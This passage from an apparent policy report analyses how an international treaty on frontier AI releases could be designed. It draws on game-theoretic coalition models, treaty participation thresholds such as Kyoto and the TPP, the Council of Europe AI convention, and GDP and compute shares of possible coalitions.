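| 20 | 50 | – | 1,000 |

With four members, no member wants to leave. The other three would lose 1 each if they continued cooperating, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 2. No outsider wants to join either, because it gets 12 outside and would get only 5 as the fifth member. Cooperation therefore stops at four states and produces a fifth of the possible gain, although full cooperation would give every state 50.

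The size of this coalition doesn't depend on how many states there are, so with the same costs and benefits it would still have four members in a world of 190. It grows when cooperation is worth less. If b falls to 0.6, the smallest coalition has 17 of the 20 states, but full cooperation would then give each state only 2. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it.

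Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found much the same in a model where members raise their carbon price as their group grows. Stable groups of identical countries had only two or three members, however many countries the model included.

These models treat states as identical, but most states have no frontier AI developer, so a release mandate would burden them little and achieve little if they passed one. The four countries in the example would therefore all have to host frontier developers, and there may not be four that do. Having few host countries could make enforcement easier, however. Barrett explains that full cooperation may become impossible to enforce with three or more players, because they can renegotiate after someone cheats. Between two states, the threat is simple. If China dropped its mandate, the United States would have good reason to drop its own, and China would know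 that.

### Can a participation threshold bring in everyone?

A treaty's participation threshold can be well above the size of the smallest stable coalition. Suppose the 20 states agree that their treaty will enter into force only when all of them have ratified it. Every state is now pivotal, because the treaty fails without it. A state that stays out gets 0 rather than 57, so it ratifies and gets 50.

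A threshold also makes it safe to ratify early, just as Maryland could safely be the first to join the popular vote compact. But a threshold of 20 gives each state a veto, including any state that dislikes the treaty or has a slow legislature.

The harder problem is keeping members once the treaty has started. A state that leaves gets 57 instead of 50. The other 19 could punish it by abandoning the treaty, but they would then get 0 each instead of 47, so they would probably carry on. A state thinking of leaving can predict this. A second state then has the same reason to leave, and so on until only four members remain, when the threat to abandon the treaty becomes believable.

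The law doesn't strengthen the threat. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally stays in force even if its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect. States can also go ahead without a country they had hoped to include, as they did when the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol.

The threat to stop cooperating if a country leaves is more believable for release gates than the 20-state example suggests, because gates are closer to a weakest-link good. Once a capable host country leaves, the others get little safety from keeping their gates and may lose customers, so they would have a reason to drop them. A threshold that includes every host country could therefore keep countries in the agreement after it starts, but the others would need to notice a departure quickly. A state that could release ungated models for six months before anyone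 responded might find leaving worthwhile.

Governments would also have to agree on where the threshold for catastrophe lies. If every state knew where it was, and that its own restraint was needed to avoid crossing it, each would have an interest in holding back as long as enough others did. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports that this incentive fails when states are uncertain where the threshold is, because each is then tempted to free-ride again. Laboratory results in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that the uncertainty may need to shrink to between 10 and 30 percent of the threshold's value. Nobody can yet say with anything like that precision how capable an AI model must be before its release becomes catastrophic.

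### Penalties for staying out

Nordhaus proposed a climate club to counter free-riding. Its members would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff makes staying out expensive, and a small tariff also benefits the countries that impose it. In Nordhaus's model, an extra 1 percent American tariff on Chinese goods raises US national income by 0.1 percent and lowers China's by 0.018 percent.

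This is an advantage over most punishments, which hurt the countries that impose them. Refusing to export AI chips, for example, reduces the chipmakers' sales.

Nordhaus tested the idea with a model of 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India. He ran 44 versions of the club, each combining one of four carbon prices with a tariff from 0 to 10 percent. In each version, a computer searched for a stable group, one that no set of regions could gain by joining or leaving.

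| Carbon price per ton | What it took to bring regions in |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Tariffs of about 2 percent brought in all or nearly all |
| $50 | Tariffs of 5 percent or more achieved over 90 percent of the possible gain |
| $100 | Some regions stayed out even at 10 percent |

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. For example, if the other rich countries were already members and the carbon price was $25, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out of a club without tariffs. If the club had a 4 percent tariff, the United States would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining.

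The failure at $100 matters for AI because a stricter rule makes joining more expensive without raising the cost of the tariff to countries that stay out. A small penalty might be enough to make countries adopt a cheap publication mandate, but a release gate that cost their developers billions of dollars would require a much larger penalty.

The penalty also has to be broad. Nordhaus considered charging imports only for the carbon emitted in making them, but concluded that this would do little to make countries join. The EU now has such a charge at its border, and *How to navigate the EU’s CBAM trilemma* reports that EU institutions hope it will prompt other countries to adopt equally strict policies. Shutting ungated AI models out of members' markets would be a similarly narrow penalty, and a country whose developers sell mostly at home could ignore it. A tariff on all of that country's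 exports would hurt it more but would also put far more of the trading system at risk. Nordhaus thought such a club worthwhile only if its benefits clearly justified that risk.

### Retaliation and tipping

Nordhaus assumed that governments would first change trade law to forbid retaliation against the club. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, since a country refrains from imposing tariffs only if it expects the same in return. The dispute over foreign flights in the EU carbon market supports their objection. Barrett (2008) had also warned, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility.

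Penalties can still work when countries retaliate, but more countries are needed to make them work. In the example with 20 states, a state that joins gives up 10 and gets 3 back from its own compliance, for a net loss of 7. If each member imposes a penalty of 1 on every outsider, a state that stays out loses 1 for each member, so joining becomes the better choice once there are eight members. From then on, each new member raises the gain from joining for those still outside, until all 20 are in. Economists call this tipping, and the number of members at which it starts is the tipping point.

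If the outsiders retaliate with penalties of the same size, the tipping point rises from eight members to 14, because a state that joins early is punished by almost everyone else. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, where states are identical, retaliation always puts the tipping point above half of the other countries. Real countries are unequal, and a government would probably care more about the members' share of its trade than about their number.

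Until membership reaches the tipping point, the states that join are worse off for it. A participation threshold can solve this problem by delaying both the duties and the penalties until enough states have ratified. With a threshold of 14, no state fights a trade war alongside only a handful of allies, and once the treaty takes effect, the other six do better by joining.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. Players could vote to link trade to a public good, so that those who contributed and those who didn't would put tariffs on each other. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote imposed the linked game on everyone. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three or four votes, depending on the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to contribute.

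| Gains from trade | Rule | Groups that tried linking, out of 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unilateral | 19 | 15 succeeded |
| High | Multilateral | 19 | Almost all succeeded |
| Low | Unilateral | 20 | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Low | Multilateral | About 15 | All of these succeeded |

Groups tried linking sooner when one player could start it, but they failed more often. The players were students with equal payoffs, not governments, so the success rates are weak evidence about treaties. Still, the difference between the rules suggests a risk in starting with one country's AI law. The first country can safely impose the duty on its own developers, but it would do better to delay penalties on other countries until enough governments are ready to impose them together.

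The Montreal Protocol combined a participation threshold with a ban on trade with non-members. According to Barrett's 1999 article, the threat to ban trade was believable mainly because of leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. Members that cut their own production wanted to prevent this, so they had a reason to block the trade. Countries with release gates might likewise want to block ungated foreign models that were taking their developers' customers. A publication mandate gives a country less reason to block foreign models, because the mandate doesn't hold back its developers' sales.

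### A joining threshold for AI developers

A simple model posted on an online forum in 2026 applies the same logic to AI developers. It asks how much of the world's frontier AI capacity an agreement must cover before an honest developer gains by joining. The threshold is

c* = (C + p·F − V0) / ΔV.

The symbols have these meanings:

- **c\*** is the coverage at which joining breaks even. Coverage here is the share of frontier AI capacity that is inside the agreement and that inspectors can credibly verify. (In the 20-state example, c meant a cost.)
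- **C** is the developer's cost of following the rules.
- **p** is the chance that it suffers a sanction by mistake although it has followed them.
- **F** is what that sanction would cost it, for example through a fine or the loss of a licence.
- **V0** is the value of membership when coverage is zero.
- **ΔV** is how much that value grows as coverage rises from zero to 100 percent.

The top of the fraction is what a developer would lose by joining an agreement with no other members. The bottom is how much wider coverage can make up for that loss. In the post's example, C is 0.20, p is 6 percent, F is 1.46, V0 is zero and ΔV is 0.80. The money values could be in billions of euros. The expected cost of a mistaken sanction is 0.06 × 1.46, or about 0.088, so

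c* = (0.20 + 0.088 − 0) / 0.80 = 0.36.

A developer would therefore join once coverage exceeded 36 percent.

The inputs are invented, and the author reports having no formal training in game theory. The model is useful for seeing what the threshold depends on, but not for estimating its actual value. If ΔV were half as large, the threshold would be 72 percent. If V0, the value of membership with no other members, were 0.20, the threshold would fall to 11 percent, and at 0.29 developers would join without waiting for anyone. An agreement could raise V0 by offering something that doesn't depend on coverage, such as faster approval of new models or access to government computing power.

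Sanctions have to be large enough to stop members from cheating, but larger sanctions make joining less attractive because an honest developer might be sanctioned by mistake. Better detection deters cheating without this drawback. Reducing mistaken sanctions also deters cheating, and it makes joining more attractive and lowers the joining threshold.

In the model, developers choose whether to join, but a national law binds every developer in its territory. One host country could therefore provide the initial coverage by itself. If it had half of the world's frontier capacity, its law would raise coverage above the 36 percent in the example, and developers elsewhere would gain by joining. But if inspectors could verify only half of that capacity, effective coverage would be 25 percent, and developers elsewhere would stay out.

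## How have treaties set the number of countries and the share they require?

A treaty's participation threshold, usually set in a short article near the end of the text, determines which governments can stop the treaty from taking effect. The 20 states in the theoretical example were identical, so their threshold could only be a number of states. Real states are very unequal, and many treaties also require a share of some total, such as emissions, trade or GDP.

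### Four kinds of threshold

Some treaties require only a set number of ratifications. Others require the ratifying countries to account for a set share of the activity the treaty regulates, usually along with a minimum number of ratifications. A few name the states that must ratify, and at least one required a share of GDP.

| Type | Agreement | What it required | Agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
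| Count | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 states | July 2017 | In force January 2021 |
| Count | Council of Europe AI convention | 5 signatories, including 3 Council of Europe members | May 2024 | Not in force |
| Count | Successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 6 signatories, or half of them if that was fewer | March 2018 | In force December 2018 |
| Share of activity | Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | September 1987 | In force January 1989 |
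| Share of activity | Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | December 1997 | In force February 2005 |
| Share of activity | Paris Agreement | 55 states with an estimated 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | In force November 2016 |
| Share of activity | Information Technology Agreement | Participants with about 90% of world trade in the products | December 1996 | Tariff cuts from July 1997 |
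| Share of activity | Hong Kong ship-recycling convention | 15 states with 40% of world shipping tonnage and enough recycling capacity | May 2009 | In force June 2025 |
| Named states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states on a list | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Share of GDP | Trans-Pacific Partnership | 6 of 12 signatories, with 85% of the twelve's combined GDP in 2013 | February 2016 | Never in force |

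Most of these clauses add a waiting period, from 30 days for the Paris Agreement to two years for the ship-recycling convention.

The Information Technology Agreement, which removed tariffs on computers, chips and telecoms equipment, set no minimum number of members but required them to account for 90 percent of world trade in those products. This threshold was meant to prevent free-riding. Members had to give the same tariff cuts to every country in the World Trade Organization (WTO), including those that kept their own tariffs, so they wanted nearly all the large traders to join before the cuts began. The 29 governments that announced the agreement accounted for about 83 percent of the trade, and enough others joined by the following spring to pass 90 percent.

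A publication mandate would also benefit those outside the treaty. Host countries that didn't want to give research away to rivals could copy this solution by delaying the duty to publish until the treaty covered nearly all frontier developers.

The nuclear test ban has the strictest rule in the table. The 44 states it names took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

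India objected to the clause because it made the treaty depend on India joining, which India had already refused to do. The list is also out of date. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is on it because of a research reactor, but the United Arab Emirates, which has since built four large power reactors, is not. A list of countries that host frontier AI developers would probably go out of date much faster.

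### Which countries can block a treaty alone?

Suppose a treaty needs states with T percent of some total, and a country with s percent refuses to join. The others can reach at most 100 − s. The country therefore has a veto if

s > 100 − T.

If a treaty requires ratification by countries that together hold T percent of a total, such as world GDP, any country with more than 100 − T percent has a veto. A threshold of 55 percent gives a veto to any country with more than 45 percent, and a threshold of 90 percent gives one to any country with more than 10 percent. If countries with a combined share of r percent have already refused, any remaining country with more than 100 − T − r percent can block the treaty. If the treaty requires only a certain number of ratifications, no state has a veto unless every eligible state must ratify. When k of n eligible states must ratify, it takes n − k + 1 refusals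 to block the treaty.

The **Trans-Pacific Partnership** (TPP) was a trade agreement between twelve countries around the Pacific. It would have taken effect 60 days after all twelve ratified. If they hadn't all ratified within two years of signing, six would be enough, provided they had 85 percent of the group's GDP. Any country with more than 15 percent could then block the agreement by not ratifying.

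The treaty specified 2013 figures from the International Monetary Fund, which give the United States about 60 percent and Japan about 18 percent. Both countries therefore had a veto. CSIS published shares based on 2017 World Bank data, which lead to the same conclusion.

| | Share in 2013 | Share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 60% | 64.7% |
| Japan | About 18% | 16.3% |
| Australia, Canada and Mexico together | About 17% | 13.8% |
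| The other seven together | About 5% | 5.2% |

The choice of year mattered more for the middle-sized economies. Australia, Canada and Mexico could have blocked the treaty together on the 2013 figures but not on the 2017 ones. The seven smallest economies, with only 5 percent of the signatories' GDP, could also have blocked it together, because five signatories would have been left.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) could not take effect without the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What's Next for the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)?*, candidates from both parties attacked the deal during the 2016 presidential election, and Congress never ratified it. President Trump withdrew in January 2017. Japan and New Zealand ratified anyway, but the treaty still needed four more ratifications, including that of the United States, according to the New Zealand Ministry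 of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement (TPP)*.

At first, no country could block the **Kyoto Protocol** alone. Blocking it required refusals from countries that had produced more than 45 percent of the industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990, and the United States, the largest emitter, had produced 36.1 percent. Once the United States refused to ratify, further refusals totalling more than 8.9 percent were enough, and Australia's refusal, at 2.1 percent, lowered that to 6.8 percent. Russia, with 17.4 percent, could then block the treaty alone. Japan, with 8.5 percent, could too, but only because Australia had also refused.

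Japan and the EU members ratified in 2002. Iceland became the 55th state to ratify that May, which left only the emissions requirement unmet. By 2004, the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for 44.2 percent of the emissions, and without the United States, only Russia could bring the total above 55 percent.

Russia used this position to win concessions. In 2001, other governments agreed to raise the credit it could claim for its forests from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the EU agreed terms for Russia to enter the WTO, and President Putin said this would help with ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect 90 days later. If an AI treaty lost one large host country, the remaining governments could likewise have to negotiate with the next one on that country's terms.

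The Paris Agreement used the same two numbers as Kyoto but measured the required share against world emissions, which are spread over many more countries. On the official list, China had about 20 percent and the United States about 18 percent, so together they could not have blocked it. The agreement entered into force less than eleven months after governments adopted it. The United States has since left twice, and the agreement stayed in force both times.

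Governments can also get around a veto by applying a treaty provisionally. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 never formally entered into force, because that required acceptance by governments with 85 percent of the founding group's external trade. Eight governments, including those of the United States and Britain, began applying it provisionally in January 1948, and it governed much of world trade for 47 years.

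### How eleven Pacific countries went on without the United States

The other eleven TPP countries signed a new agreement in March 2018. It kept most of the old text but dropped the GDP test, so six ratifications were enough. Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Singapore had ratified by 31 October, and the agreement took effect 60 days later.

Keeping the 85 percent test would have let either Japan, with 46.1 percent of the smaller group's GDP, or Canada, with 15.6 percent, block the agreement. Canada was a real worry because its prime minister had missed a November 2017 meeting where the leaders planned to endorse the deal.

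Both countries were among the first six to ratify. Those six had 90.2 percent of the eleven countries' GDP, so the new agreement would have passed the old test. The decisive change was leaving American GDP out of the total.

The original twelve countries had about 40 percent of the world economy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The eleven that went ahead without the United States had 35 percent of the twelve's GDP, or about 14 percent of the world economy. They suspended many rules that only the United States had really wanted, such as longer copyright terms and extra protection for a new class of medicines. They suspended these rules rather than deleting them in case the United States came back. It hasn't, but the United Kingdom joined in December 2024.

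A trade agreement can survive the loss of its largest member because the others still lower tariffs for one another and can deny the benefit to outsiders. If governments rewrote an AI treaty without the United States, they could keep a publication mandate going in much the same way. They could not do this with a release gate, because it is closer to a weakest-link good, where everyone's protection depends on the country that does the least.

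### A threshold for two kinds of country

Old ships mostly go to Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, where workers break them up on beaches and handle asbestos and oil with little protection. Under the Hong Kong convention of 2009, ships registered in a member state may be broken up only at authorised yards, and yards in a member state may accept only ships that meet the convention's rules.

The convention needed both kinds of country. If only the states where owners register their ships had joined, the owners would have had too few authorised yards to use. If only the recycling states had joined, their yards would have lost business to cheaper competitors. The convention therefore set three conditions and would take effect two years after states had met all of them:

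- At least 15 states had joined.
- Their merchant fleets made up at least 40 percent of the world's gross tonnage.
- Their yards could recycle at least 3 percent of those fleets' tonnage in a year, taking each state's busiest year in the previous ten.

Meeting these conditions took 14 years. Liberia, which has one of the world's largest registered fleets, and Bangladesh, one of the largest ship recyclers, both joined on 26 June 2023. That brought the total to 22 states, with about 46 percent of world tonnage and a recycling capacity equal to about 3.3 percent of their fleets.

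The third condition measures recycling capacity against the members' own fleets. If the members have 600 million tons of shipping, their yards must be able to recycle 18 million tons a year. If a state with 150 million tons and no yards then joins, the requirement rises to 22.5 million. A new member can therefore help meet one condition while making the third harder to meet. Requiring a fixed share of the world's recycling capacity would have avoided this.

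Counting ships by where owners register them was another weakness. The EU passed its own stricter recycling law in 2013 for ships under its members' flags, but owners could escape it by registering a ship elsewhere before its last voyage. An AI treaty would have a similar problem if it counted developers only by their legal headquarters.

A two-part requirement suits AI well, because the countries with the most customers are not always the ones with the developers. A treaty could require its members to have both a certain share of world GDP and a certain share of frontier computing power. Fifty wealthy countries with no frontier developer would then not be enough, nor would a single host country with a modest share of world GDP.

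But each extra test can give one country a veto. If the United States had 70 percent of frontier computing power, for example, it could block the treaty under any computing-power threshold above 30 percent, no matter how many other countries joined. That may be acceptable for a release gate, but a publication mandate could work with a lower threshold.

### Treaties that take effect without the states that matter

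The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, test, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Honduras became the 50th state to ratify it in October 2020, which brought the treaty into force 90 days later. At that point it covered about a quarter of the UN's members. None of the nine countries that own the world's nuclear weapons has joined.

The nuclear ban treaty could realistically require 50 states because 122 had voted for the text, and most of them gave up nothing by joining. Many supporters wanted the treaty to make nuclear weapons less acceptable, which it could do without nuclear-armed members. A treaty meant to stop dangerous AI releases could not succeed without the countries that have frontier developers. If any 50 states were enough, it could enter into force while every frontier developer carried on as before. The Loop's *What the Council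 of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* warns that efforts to govern AI through the UN may run into the same difficulty as the nuclear ban.

The nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, but from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test explosion. The treaty may not be the only reason for this restraint, because the United States and Russia had stopped testing before it opened for signature in 1996. But it gave countries that had stopped testing a common rule and a way to check on one another. The treaty organisation has built a network of about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected the North Korean tests.

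### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI also requires only a set number of countries, not a share. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Countries that join the treaty promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

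According to the legal publisher LexBlog, five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. In October it was still the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Even if four others have ratified since, the convention cannot be in force in December 2026 because of the three-month wait.

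The EU's ratification counts as only one of the five the treaty needs. It doesn't count toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not itself a member. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could provide the other four. Together they have fewer than 600,000 people and no frontier AI developer.

The threshold is so low that no single country can block the convention, yet it has still not taken effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives several reasons, drawing partly on work by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Governments get most of the credit for supporting the convention when they sign it, while ratification may require a vote in parliament and new laws. Once in force, the convention would also create a conference of the parties to interpret it and monitor members. Some governments may not want such a body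 to limit their choices while rival countries remain unrestricted.

The convention would require little of AI developers. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each member must address the risks but can choose how. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

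This arrangement was a concession to the United States. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that the EU wanted the convention to cover companies unless a government opted out. American negotiators, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, insisted that it exclude companies unless a government opted in. The Americans had no federal AI law to build on and didn't want to act before Congress did.

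The two sides swapped positions on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover it, so that China could not join without accepting limits on how its security services used AI. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree to this, and the final text exempts national security. The text also exempts most research on systems not yet in use, so a developer could test a dangerous model internally without being covered by the convention.

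The convention's closest provision to a release gate covers testing systems before their first use. It applies only "where appropriate", so each government decides when testing is needed.

Negotiators accepted these weaknesses to attract more countries. Hoxtell writes that many EU governments preferred a broad treaty to an ambitious one that few states would join. So far the treaty has signatures but hardly any ratifications. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified, so the main concession it won from the EU has not yet brought it into the treaty.

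The convention does provide some evidence that national law can prepare the way for a treaty. The EU could ratify first because the AI Act already met most of the requirements, while the United States had no similar law, which limited what it could offer. Switzerland, another signatory, was still preparing binding measures in late October, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). But a country that ratifies because it already complies has little to change afterwards, so the first ratifications may matter least.

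Participation outside Europe is also low. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the text, none of them from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Only five have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China did not take part in the negotiations, so it can join only by invitation, with the unanimous consent of the members, and only after the convention has entered into force. That requires four more signatories to ratify it.

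## Is GDP the right measure, or the location of the developers?

The main measures an AI treaty could use for its required share are world GDP, frontier developers, AI computing power and chip production. The choice matters a lot because the governments that called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 together had nearly as much GDP as the United States, if the whole EU is counted, but no leading developer.

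### What each measure shows

GDP is a rough measure of how many paying customers a coalition could deny a developer. But it has been a poor proxy for AI sales so far, as Anthropic's reliance on American customers shows. Ireland's GDP also overstates the size of its economy because multinationals book so much profit there. The Irish statistics office publishes an adjusted figure that is about 40 percent lower.

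**The number of frontier developers a coalition hosts** shows how many of these companies it can command directly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). All six are American. Five of them mainly build models, which matches the Institute for Security and Technology's count of about five frontier developers worldwide.

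Britain shows how little a large economy can do if it doesn't host the developers. It has the world's sixth-largest GDP and a respected public body for testing AI, the AI Security Institute. But until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access to their models.

Counting developers can mislead too, because someone has to decide which ones are at the frontier, and that may change with the next model. The host country isn't always clear either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so both governments have some power over it.

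A coalition's share of **AI computing power** shows how much training it could monitor or limit. This measure appeals to inspectors because large data centres are hard to hide. But the share can be counted by where the chips are or by who owns them. An American company with a data centre in Norway, for example, still has to obey American law. Much of the world's computing power also runs existing models instead of training new ones.

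**Control of chip production** shows whether a coalition could cut off future computing power. Chipmaking is a chain of steps, and one missing step stops the rest. A coalition's combined share of the industry therefore matters less than whether it controls at least one step that nobody else can replace quickly. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and American companies design most of the ones used for AI.

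Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and it can't join UN treaties. A treaty that required states with most of the world's advanced chip production to join might therefore never enter into force. The negotiators could copy trade agreements, which admit Taiwan as a customs territory. Taiwan was an original participant in the Information Technology Agreement on that basis.

### Two ways to measure GDP

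Nominal GDP converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. GDP at purchasing-power parity (PPP) also adjusts for differences in prices between countries. If a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and the equivalent of $10 in Chengdu, the Chengdu haircut adds $10 to China's nominal GDP and about $30 to its GDP at PPP.

The United States has the largest economy by nominal GDP, but China's is larger at purchasing power parity (PPP). The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 put China's 2025 GDP at $19.4 trillion in nominal terms and about $41 trillion at PPP.

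| | Nominal share of world GDP | PPP share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | About 15% |
| China | 17% | About 20% |

Whether a country could meet a treaty threshold of 20 percent of world GDP, suggested in one proposal, depends on whether GDP is measured in nominal terms or at purchasing power parity (PPP). The United States could meet it alone in nominal terms but would fall well short at PPP. China would fall short in nominal terms, and at PPP it would be so close to the threshold that a routine revision of the statistics could move it from one side to the other.

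Nominal GDP suits a treaty that relies on market access, because developers sell in dollars or other major currencies, and low local prices in China don't help a Chinese company pay for an American model. GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) is a better measure of what a country could build for itself, since the country pays its own engineers and construction workers at local prices. But a country that imports its chips pays the world price for them, so PPP overstates how much computing power it can buy.

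### Six coalitions compared

The table uses nominal GDP for 2025 from the same IMF report. The computing shares are for March 2025 and come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by the research group Epoch AI. It found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in known AI clusters, China about 15 percent and the EU about 5 percent. "Leading developers" are the five American companies that signed the White House accord.

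| Coalition | World GDP | Leading developers | AI computing power | Role in chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 5 | 75% | Designs most AI chips; makes some of the machines |
| EU | 18% | 0 | 5% | Sole maker of the most advanced printing machines |
| United States and China | 43% | 5, plus their closest rivals | 90% | American designs; China's own factories and metals |
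| G7 | 44% | 5 | More than 75% | American designs; Japanese machines and materials |
| September 2026 call | 15%, or 25% with the whole EU | 0 | Under 10% | Includes the Netherlands, home of ASML |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | At least 17% | 0, but includes their Chinese rivals | At least 15% | China's own factories and metals |

The GDP figures come from these sums, in trillions of dollars, against a world total of 117.2:

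- **United States:** 30.6 ÷ 117.2 = 26%.
- **EU:** 21.1 ÷ 117.2 = 18%.
- **United States and China:** 30.6 + 19.4 = 50.0, and 50.0 ÷ 117.2 = 43%.
- **G7:** United States 30.6 + Germany 5.0 + Japan 4.3 + Britain 4.0 + France 3.4 + Italy 2.5 + Canada 2.3 = 52.1, and 52.1 ÷ 117.2 = 44%.
- **September call, countries only:** Germany 5.0 + Canada 2.3 + Spain 1.9 + Australia 1.8 + Türkiye 1.6 + Netherlands 1.3 + fourteen others 4.2 = 18.1, and 18.1 ÷ 117.2 = 15%.
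- **September call with the whole EU:** 18.1 − 9.8 for the eight EU members already counted + 21.1 for the EU = 29.4, and 29.4 ÷ 117.2 = 25%.
- **World AI Cooperation Organization:** China's 19.4 ÷ 117.2 = 17%. This is a minimum, since the other 28 signatories add to it.

The computing figures are the least reliable in the table. Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and companies have added a lot more since March 2025. China may also have clusters that outsiders don't know about. The American lead is so large that these problems probably don't change the ranking, but the 75 percent figure is too uncertain to write into a treaty.

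The G7 has almost the same combined GDP as the United States and China, but a G7 agreement would leave out the Chinese developers, who were only months behind. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the companies that might release a dangerous model in the next year or two.

The other G7 members also depend on the United States more than the group's total GDP suggests. Without the United States, the group has 18 percent of world GDP and none of the five leading developers. At the G7 summit in June 2026, days after Washington had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners off its best models, the other leaders were asking for access. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let approved countries or companies use the models. President Macron of France argued that nobody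 would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He was appealing to America's interest in its foreign customers, which is about the only leverage that GDP gives the other six.

### The September 2026 call

The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland organised a joint statement before the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the names. The leaders asked for:

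- companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks
- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents
- UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

News reports differ on who signed. The Finnish list of 21 September names 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries plus the Commission, possibly because the statement stayed open to new signatures. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian signatory, but Bahrain, Kazakhstan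 and the United Arab Emirates are also on the list. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India are not on it. France is also absent.

It is also unclear how much of the EU to count. The Commission's president signed, but only eight of the 27 member states did, and her signature doesn't commit France or Italy to supporting a new UN institution. Counting the whole EU makes sense for market access, because the AI Act applies in all 27 countries, but 15 percent is the safer figure for a treaty that each state has to ratify.

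The signatories and the whole EU together have 25 percent of world GDP. The illustrative developer has revenue of $50 billion and a profit margin of 40 percent. If we assume its sales are spread around the world in proportion to GDP, these countries look strong enough to impose the $5 billion rule on it by turning the call into law and shutting out any developer that doesn't comply.

If its sales were more like Anthropic's, about 35 percent of its revenue would come from outside the United States, and almost none of that from China. The countries other than those two have 57 percent of world GDP, and the coalition has 25 of those 57 points, or 44 percent. Its share of the developer's revenue would therefore be about

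0.44 × 35% = 15%,

and the profit at stake would be 15 percent of $20 billion, or $3 billion a year. The United States, with almost the same GDP, would account for 65 percent of revenue and $13 billion of profit. It could also simply order the company to comply.

So the signatories could probably impose a publication mandate and a fairly cheap release gate, but not an expensive one. Even $3 billion is optimistic, because every signatory would need similar laws. Among the signatories that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and its members had binding duties on developers of general-purpose models.

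GDP also doesn't measure the signatories' strongest leverage, which is over chip supplies, a subject the call doesn't mention. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and Germany makes the mirrors that ASML's machines depend on. These two countries could slow the growth of AI computing everywhere by refusing to export or service the machines, though they would suffer heavily from lost sales and American anger.

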